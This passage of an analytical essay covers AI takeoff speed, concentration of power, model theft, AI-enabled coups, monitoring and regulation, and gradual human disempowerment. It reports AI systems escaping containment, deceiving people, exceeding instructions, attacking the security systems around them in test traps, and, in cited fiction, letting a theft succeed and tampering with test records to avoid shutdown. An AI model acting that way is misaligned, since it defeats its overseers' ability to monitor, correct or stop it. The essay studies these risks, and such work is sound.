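So the same acceleration can make a small lead decisive or almost useless. Kokotajlo concludes in his review that shared progress works strongly against any one project gaining a decisive advantage, but he still thought a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. That makes the concentration of research at least as important as the pace of takeoff.

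A country might also pull ahead through economic growth, without keeping its technology secret at first or attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more AI and robots, and growth may accelerate as the economy gets bigger. Forethought models this with:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's output at the start, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose one economy starts at 60 units of output and another at 40, with the same k and no trade between them. When the larger has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller has reached only 100. The larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%, and it keeps rising.

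The leader needs more than half of world output to do this, since otherwise everyone else could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and would have a little over 70% if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. Forethought bases the eightfold figure on Britain, whose share of world output rose by that much during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

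Copying is again the main obstacle. American AI companies would profit by directing workers and machines in, say, German factories, but the robots built there would be in Germany. To stay ahead, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. A commenter under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI had replaced the human researchers, because no humans would still know the secrets. If that's right, a head start of years would certainly be enough to outgrow the rest, and a head start of months might be.

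### What if someone steals the model?

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model, so a theft could suddenly erase most of a lead.

The scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, written at the start of 2026, changes *AI 2027* so that three American companies are only a month apart, while DeepCent is more than six months behind. Chinese hackers steal an American model and DeepCent builds on it. Later Agent-4, which helps to run OpenBrain's security and expects its developers to shut it down, lets another theft succeed. By November 2027 China is ahead. The scenario is fiction and is not evidence of how likely such thefts are, but it shows how a misaligned system could use the rivalry between countries to escape from its developer.

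A stolen copy also goes out of date. If progress ran at a hundred times the normal pace, a one-week delay would put the thief behind by nearly two years of normal progress, and catching up takes computing power that the thief may not have. A single theft would therefore matter less in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, as long as the victim noticed and prevented another. Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on the outputs of a better one. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to counter distillation and tighten controls on chips so that the country has more time to manage the automation of AI research.

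The theft of AI models both helps and hurts human control. It gives more groups access to powerful AI, which makes it harder for one group to dominate. But a company that expects someone to steal its model can't count on having time to be careful.

### How a small group could seize power

Power could also become concentrated inside the company or country that wins the contest. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

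- Leaders could replace soldiers, officials and engineers with AI systems that obey them alone. A president or general planning a coup today needs the cooperation of people who may refuse.
- A company's chief executive could have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually to systems that the army buys.
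- A few people could have sole use of the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Speed has its largest effect on the advantage that comes from sole use of a new model. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. For example, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. At the ordinary pace of progress, such a delay leaves the public slightly behind, but if AI made three years' worth of progress in four months, the same delay would leave a few executives and officials with abilities that nobody outside could match or even assess. Companies would also have reason to restrict access to such systems, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

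The other two routes don't require a fast takeoff. A slower one would give auditors more time to find hidden loyalties, but also give armies more time to adopt the compromised systems. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk serious even with several leading projects, but think it is much higher with only one, because nobody else would have the expertise to check its models.

Successful alignment doesn't remove this danger, since an AI that reliably does what its developer wants will also help a developer who wants to seize power. A coup could be worse if alignment fails. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argues that people attempting one would have to trust their AI with the means of taking power, and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, they would have removed most of the obstacles to the AI taking power itself.

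### Would many competitors keep each other in check?

Having many developers with similar systems could preserve a balance of power. No developer could defy all the others, their systems could examine one another for hidden loyalties, and an army could buy from several suppliers. It would also be easier to shut down a dangerous system. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the American government has a rival company's system test OpenBrain's Agent-4. Agent-4 tampers with its records and confuses the human experts, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down anyway. That decision would have been much harder without another advanced system for the country to rely on.

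A balance between AI systems doesn't necessarily protect people. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems are fairly evenly matched and avoid a war by making a deal. The deal comes at the expense of all humans in the race ending, and at the expense of China's government in the slowdown ending. People benefit from the balance only if at least some of the powerful systems act on their behalf.

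Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues that people could lose control through competition between companies. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario called the "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that hold back lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow. Goods become so cheap that no court can find that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on those companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

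Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and countries loosen strict rules because they are losing business to countries with lax ones. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or a different person leads. If he is right, making one company's AI safe achieves little, because a less careful company takes its place. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

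Critch's argument is weakest in the step from competition to disaster. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could make the same trades and earn the same profits without using up the oxygen they need. Critch's companies run on systems whose aims nobody can read, so the disaster seems to depend partly on failed alignment. Competition still explains why companies would adopt such systems before anyone understood them.

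Critch expects these processes in both slow and fast takeoffs. A slower takeoff would give governments more time to agree on common rules, but competition would also have longer to weaken any company or country that resisted. So a slower takeoff probably reduces this risk less than it reduces the risk of a single system suddenly taking over.

### The case for a fast takeoff

The best of these arguments for speed is that a large lead gives a developer time to be cautious. OpenBrain's committee finds it so hard to stop because DeepCent is only two months behind. If DeepCent were two years behind, OpenBrain could shut down Agent-4, spend a year rebuilding it and still be ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that real companies also feel unable to slow down alone, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed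 a petition for an international framework that could restrain development.

This is really an argument for a large lead. A fast takeoff doesn't add months to a lead, but it lets the leader do more in each month. AI researchers working at a hundred times the normal pace could do nearly 17 years' worth of safety work in a two-month pause. A leader that used the time well might then prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019 that such a leader could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects, without taking over the world itself.

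The leader would be relying on AI to do the safety work before knowing whether it could trust that AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about ten human experts on alignment and a huge number of AI assistants. The assistants write code and run experiments quickly, but people still have to judge, at human speed, which solutions are real and which only look convincing.

A fast takeoff also leaves less time for destructive competition. If one careful project pulled far ahead within months, there wouldn't be years in which companies cut corners to keep up with each other and rival states built robot armies. The most dangerous period might be when rivals are nearly equal. In the slowdown ending, China considers going to war while the two sides are level, because it expects to fall behind.

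But a slower takeoff doesn't have to mean a longer race. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, under a verified agreement between the major powers. Its supporters argue that this would reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the concentration of power. Without such an agreement, a developer that slows down alone gives up its lead.

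The case for speed also depends on the winner being careful, which outsiders would have little chance of checking. The larger its lead, the fewer people elsewhere could inspect its systems or resist its decisions. Nobody could force a company two years ahead to spend a year being cautious, even though it could do so and still be in the lead.

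## What can people do with extra time, and have they used it so far?

Extra time gives safety researchers real systems to study, and it gives the public, competitors and governments a chance to react. How much this helps depends on how quickly they act. Since 2023, AI companies have sometimes acted on a warning within weeks, while legislatures have taken years. At those speeds, people could do a fair amount during a decade-long takeoff, but in a one-year takeoff almost everything would depend on what the companies chose to do.

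### Three reasons to want a slow takeoff

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave three reasons to expect a takeoff lasting years or decades to go better than one lasting months or less.

First, safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were trying to make safe. In 2014 they had to guess what human-level AI would look like, and much of their work might be useless for the systems companies eventually built. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a clearer idea of the threat could make this work several times more valuable. Their own essay shows how hard it was to guess, since it discussed AI modelled on the brain and AI that improves itself, but not language models.

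A recent case supports them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then turned the hardest tasks from that test into traps, where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model, tried this in 56% of trials when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra, a newer model, never did. Nobody could have designed this test in 2014, because nobody knew that models would cheat in this way. Astra's result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a model that recognised the trap would also have avoided it.

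Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to much stronger ones. Time could also run out in a slow takeoff. A ten-year takeoff is slow by most definitions, but it would be too short if making AI safe took eleven years of research.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second reason is that many more people would worry. They could imagine society supporting AI safety at least as strongly as it supports work on climate change, because the danger would seem imminent. That might produce hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a thousand people can't always do in a week what ten people do in two years. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the amount of extra work to matter more, and a slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential work.

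Finally, several developers would probably have advanced AI, because the first one might license copies to others and competitors would have time to catch up. This would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, and a single system that turned against people would do less damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that having many developers was good overall, and Critch's story about automated companies is one reason to doubt it.

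Having several developers also makes it harder for any one of them to give everyone more time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were adequate and that it had no reason to pause. A pause at one company gives its researchers more time with its models, but the other companies continue developing theirs.

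### Push for slow, prepare for fast

For these reasons, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise that people should generally try to make takeoff slower, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one.

The second half follows from how many people would be working on the problem. Suppose 50 researchers work on AI safety today. In a fast takeoff nobody else has time to join them, but in a slow one 5,000 more people do. One extra researcher today adds 2% to the total effort in the fast case and about 0.02% in the slow case. Even if a slow takeoff is nine times as likely, a researcher who prepares for the fast one adds about eleven times as much in expectation.

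This arithmetic assumes that all work is equally useful, which is doubtful. If a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless, a 2% increase in effort may achieve nothing. Early work can also help in a slow takeoff by giving the 5,000 newcomers methods to build on. And some preparations for a slow takeoff, such as creating a competent regulator, take years and must begin before the newcomers arrive.

The first half of the advice applies to decisions that affect how fast takeoff will be. Someone who simply assumes a fast takeoff can get these decisions wrong. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain. Safety researchers had opposed it because it would be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But such an AI may also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought people should perhaps prefer it.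 They also worried that warnings about the power of self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it.

### Decisions at ten times the speed

Extra time also matters to people outside AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask what would have happened if the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later.

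If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In the real crisis, many of his advisers wanted air strikes at first, and they needed most of a week to settle on a blockade. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

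If technology advanced ten times as fast, people couldn't think or talk ten times as fast to keep up. It would be as if technology kept its normal pace and everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine nearly a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice. At ten times the normal pace, almost ten months' worth of technological change would happen during that delay.

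MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI can do research as well as people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If the trends they describe continue, AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Even in their conservative projection, AI research effort grows fivefold a year.

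But research also needs laboratories, clinical trials and experiments, which take time however much thinking is available. The estimate allows for this by assuming that the job needs another ten times as much thinking, which growth on that scale would easily supply. The tenfold figure is a guess. If a drug trial takes three years, a million extra researchers can design a better trial but may not be able to finish it sooner. Mathematics and software would probably advance much faster than medicine.

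They argue that people should prepare for such a decade, though they don't claim it would be worse than an ordinary one, and it could bring longer lives and enormous wealth. Governments could, for example, spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. Some of this preparation can't wait for a well-behaved superintelligence, because new weapons might arrive first, and an agreement to share power is much easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with it.

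### Do people react to dangers that grow slowly?

Extra time does little good if people don't use it, and a slow takeoff could make them less inclined to. A danger that builds up through many small improvements lacks the obvious point to stop and check that a sudden danger has, and each new model that causes no disaster makes the next one look safer. By the time the danger is serious, people may also depend on AI too much to give it up.

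In two cases from physics, people seem to have taken a sudden danger seriously. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before the particle physics laboratory CERN started its largest collider, scientists examined fears that it might destroy the Earth. In both cases they concluded that it was safe and went ahead. These cases show that people will check a clear danger, but not whether they would stop if the check found a serious risk. Nobody knows what the Manhattan Project would have done if the calculation had been less reassuring.

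Genetic engineering is a better example. In the mid-1970s, biologists voluntarily held off some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, most famously at a conference at Asilomar in California. But the field was small, and almost nobody was making money from it yet.

The evidence that people ignore gradual dangers is not very strong either. Governments cut the pollution that causes acid rain, and the United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT, which had been building up in the food chain for years. People knew what the harm was and had other ways to kill insects. People have been much less willing to give up something valuable. Armies could renounce chemical weapons partly because such weapons don't work well against a prepared opponent, but no major nuclear power has cut its arsenal below what it needs to deter an attack.

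Advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons than DDT, because it is extremely valuable to whoever has it. Even with DDT, the United States took until 1972 to ban it, ten years after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made the problem famous. A response that took ten years would be quick in a fifty-year takeoff but too late in a three-year one.

### What the companies did

If a danger has no natural threshold, a company can set one in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if the model is still in development and the company does not plan to release it. A model can reach this level in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

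OpenAI had to apply this rule in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it had already paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold, did more to isolate risky work from the internet, and expanded a monitoring system that examines what models do and how they reason. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. After one of the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring adds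 about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model. It limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

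This is the best evidence so far that people can use a few weeks well. OpenAI wrote a rule before it needed one, noticed that a model might have crossed its threshold, and made real sacrifices in response. But the company decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. And Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, three years after OpenAI made its first voluntary safety commitments.

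The new precautions did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training again, 23 days after restarting its large run.

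A week later the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Testing succeeded in this case because the company found the problem before customers did and acted on it.

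Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI very little extra time, however. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI releasing models "at breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models about three weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's researchers therefore had about two months at most to work out why one model deceived people before the company released its successor. They may have found the cause in that time, or only trained away the signs of it.

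On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed a stricter standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a full "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, as other safety-critical industries do. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and for now it is training its models with weaker evidence of safety than it would ideally want.

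### What outsiders could check

Anthropic has published assessments of the risks its own models pose. For its models as of summer 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report raised its rating for misalignment to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's report also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that nobody had noticed for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but eleven months is a long time to miss it when the industry releases several models a year.

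Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the misalignment part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

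A takeoff removes this kind of safety. Models that are safe because they can't do much become less safe as they grow more capable, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. The review gave Anthropic a clear warning while the risk was still low, which is what extra time is for. The warning will have succeeded if the company has better evidence by the time its models are capable enough to be dangerous.

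The review was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. The August report covered models that existed on 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October, fourteen weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report didn't cover. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic hadn't counted the threshold as crossed, and the public learned of the disagreement sixteen weeks after 15 July.

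Access for outsiders has improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally. All of this access depended on the companies' consent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, though it removed nothing.

### What governments did

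In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* records that OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments that July and was developing its Preparedness Framework by October. Laws took much longer. California's legislature passed a safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

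The state's next attempt, SB 53, came into force in January 2026, 31 months after the statement. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, sets out what it and its successors require:

- **California's SB 53** makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report incidents within 15 days.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million.
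- **Illinois' SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is similar. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, adds that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

These laws make it harder for a company to hide a serious problem or quietly abandon its safety policy. Their effect on what companies build is less clear. OpenAI (2026) published a new governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, but the new framework drew on the company's existing Preparedness Framework. The fines are also small relative to revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

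The federal government has done less. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect that AI will probably have overtaken the best human AI researchers by then.

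### How the delays compare with the pace of AI

None of these delays is unusual by the standards of ordinary politics or business. They look different at the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse describe:

| Warning or decision | Response | Delay | Normal progress in that time at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI can't rule out Critical hacking abilities (7 August 2026) | It releases Astra with stronger safeguards (3 September 2026) | 27 days | 9 months |
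| Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | METR publishes its misalignment review (20 October 2026) | 14 weeks | Nearly 3 years |
| Illinois passes its law (July 2026) | The first audits can begin (2028) | About 18 months | 15 years |
| Company heads warn of extinction (May 2023) | California's law takes effect (January 2026) | 31 months | 26 years |

At that pace, even OpenAI's four weeks would be slow, and by the first Illinois audit, the companies' technology would have advanced as much since the law passed as it used to in fifteen years. The problem is milder at the pace METR measured at Anthropic, which is about twice the old one. The fourteen-week review was then behind by what used to be about half a year of progress, which is awkward, but the review was still useful.

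Governments may act faster in an emergency than their past delays suggest. In early 2020, many closed schools and borders within weeks of deciding that Covid-19 was dangerous. But they had already lost weeks while the virus spread. In an AI takeoff, a disaster visible enough to prompt action might come too late for that action to help.

OpenAI could act within weeks partly because it had already decided what a Critical model was and what it would do about one, and partly because it needed nobody else's agreement. A legislature does need agreement, but it can reach it beforehand by passing a law that applies automatically when a model crosses a threshold. Somebody outside the company would still have to find out quickly whether the model had crossed it. For Anthropic's July models, that took until November, and METR and Anthropic still disagree about whether they did.

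## How could people lose influence slowly, without an AI takeover?

People could lose influence even when no single model is dangerous. There would then be no particular model to justify a pause, as there was when OpenAI paused its training in 2026. If AI does most of the work in companies, government offices and the media, those institutions will hardly need people and may gradually stop serving them. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It could happen during a takeoff that lasts decades, and people might get richer for most of that time, so a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee that they stay in charge. The argument is plausible, but it relies mostly on history and economic reasoning, because AI has not yet replaced people on nearly the necessary scale.

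### Institutions serve people partly because they need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six claims:

1. The economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
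3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. A company can use its profits to win favourable laws, and then use the laws to make more profit.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case they could die out.

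The argument that people could lose influence slowly rests mostly on the idea that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Most businesses therefore have to please customers who work for a living, which protects people even though nobody designed the arrangement for that purpose. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale.

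The same dependence restrains governments that don't hold free elections. A dictator can ignore voters but still needs farmers, tax collectors and soldiers, and a regime that can't keep them fed eventually collapses. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

People could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. In Critch's "production web" scenario, companies run on AI systems whose aims nobody can work out. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system did what its owner asked, because the owners would still be competing with one another. Other researchers dispute this.

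The argument requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. If people remained better than AI at a third of all valuable work, companies and governments would still need them, and the argument would be much weaker.

### Why companies would hand over decisions

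80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing a career, describes how people might begin to lose influence. A financial firm introduces an AI system that trades better than its staff. The firm makes more money, so its competitors introduce similar systems. Some years later, the board of one of these companies changes direction against its AI's advice, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but the company loses money whenever they do.

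AI is also much easier to multiply than human skill. Training an engineer takes many years, but once a company has a system that can do an engineer's job, it can run thousands of copies day and night for the price of the computing power. Companies that depend on AI can therefore expand faster than companies that depend on staff, so investors would tend to favor them.

Regulation adds to the pressure to replace workers with AI. Suppose a clerk and an AI system can each do the same work for $40,000 a year. If the employer also has to pay $6,000 in social security contributions for the clerk but not for the AI, the AI is cheaper even though it is no better. Employers must also follow minimum wage and workplace safety rules for their workers, and few equivalent rules apply to AI.

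People may also stop learning a skill before AI can fully replace it. A student who expects AI to take over translation will study something else, and an agency that expects the same will stop training translators. Good translators then become scarce, so clients turn to AI sooner. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring junior staff and then lay people off at higher and higher levels. Companies that did this would save money immediately but stop producing the experienced managers who could later tell whether the AI was doing a good job.

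This loss of skill could be worse in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because more of the people who knew how to do the work would have retired.

### How people could get richer and still lose control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of resources. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them looks rich.

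Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use all of them. Over thirty years, output grows to 1,000 units, while the spending that people direct doubles to 200. AI systems direct the other 800, mostly toward building more computers, power stations and robots. If the population hasn't changed, people are twice as rich, but they direct a fifth of the economy instead of all of it.

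With steady growth, the change looks like this:

| Year | Total output | Spending that people direct | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 215 | 126 | 58% |
| 20 | 464 | 159 | 34% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Incomes rise by about 2.3% a year, which most voters would consider a success. People's share falls below half in the thirteenth year, when they are about a third richer than at the start, and they would see no sign of it in their daily lives. If the same changes took three years instead of thirty, people would end up in the same position but have much less time to object.

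People's smaller share of spending power matters when they and AI systems compete for the same thing. Suppose a town wants to keep a valley as farmland and an AI-run company wants to fill it with data centres. At the start, everyone who could bid for the valley was a person or was spending money on a person's behalf. Thirty years later, AI systems have four times as much to spend as all people combined.

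This competition could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. If people's incomes doubled but AI companies bid up land and energy so much that food and housing cost three times as much, people could afford only two-thirds as much of both as before. Films, games and conversation with AI might cost almost nothing, so average prices could stay flat and official statistics could still show people getting richer. Companies might also stop producing some necessities if human customers became too small a part of the economy to be worth serving.

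People would still legally own many of the companies that direct the 800 units, but it is disputed whether ownership would give them real control. If owners could change what the AI systems did with the money, the example would exaggerate how much influence they had lost. But if an owner always accepts the AI's advice because every other choice loses money, the AI is directing the spending in practice.

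80,000 Hours acknowledges that some kinds of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people living happily under benevolent AI management. But people might give up control by accident, on terms few of them would have accepted, and then be unable to take it back if the AIs stopped being benevolent.

### What happens when AI shapes culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Recipes, religions and political ideas spread when people adopt them and pass them on. Harmful ideas can spread too, but a community that adopts a very destructive one tends to lose out to other communities, and the idea disappears with it.

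This limit would weaken if AI systems created, recommended and even consumed much of culture. An idea could then spread because AI reproduces it easily, regardless of its effect on people. In a small example from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A user then got Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, to behave like Sydney with only a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread it, so this example shows only that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through human culture.

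People would have good reasons to let AI into their lives. It can offer patience, affection and personal teaching to people who can't easily get them from anyone else. As more of their friends got news and entertainment through AI, people would also find it harder to keep up without it.

Takeoff speed probably matters more for culture than for the economy. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI could test and improve persuasive material much faster than people can learn to resist it. A slower takeoff would give schools, families and journalists more time to work out which uses of AI are harmful and to warn people about them.

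Culture can also flourish while the people who make it lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, and have strengthened connections between tribes. But these cultures remain marginal within the countries that surround them. Human music and literature could similarly thrive in a society that takes most of its ideas from AI.

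### Why governments might need citizens less

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run public offices. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that governments built schools and gave more people the vote in large part because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later.

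AI could make governments much less dependent on their citizens. A government could raise most of its revenue from AI companies, use autonomous machines for policing and defence, and let AI systems draft laws and handle benefit claims. Ministers would have ordinary reasons to do so, such as saving money, reducing corruption and keeping up with rival countries. Crime might fall and public services might improve.

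Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues warned that replacing them with AI would make a coup easier, and it would also weaken citizens' influence even if nobody planned a coup. Protest might also achieve less, because a government with good enough surveillance could predict unrest and break it up early. Elections could continue, but politicians might depend on AI to tell them which laws were possible and even what existing law meant.

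Drago and Laine call this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse in the long run than other countries. A government that can pay its bills from oil gains little by educating its citizens and doesn't need to persuade them to pay taxes. Drago and Laine think AI could have the same effect on governments and companies. They expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and needs workers to pump it, whereas AI keeps improving and could replace the workers.

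A rising share of government revenue from taxes on AI companies could be a sign that people are losing influence. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If taxes on AI companies came to provide as large a share elsewhere as oil does in these two countries, those governments would depend much less on their citizens' work.

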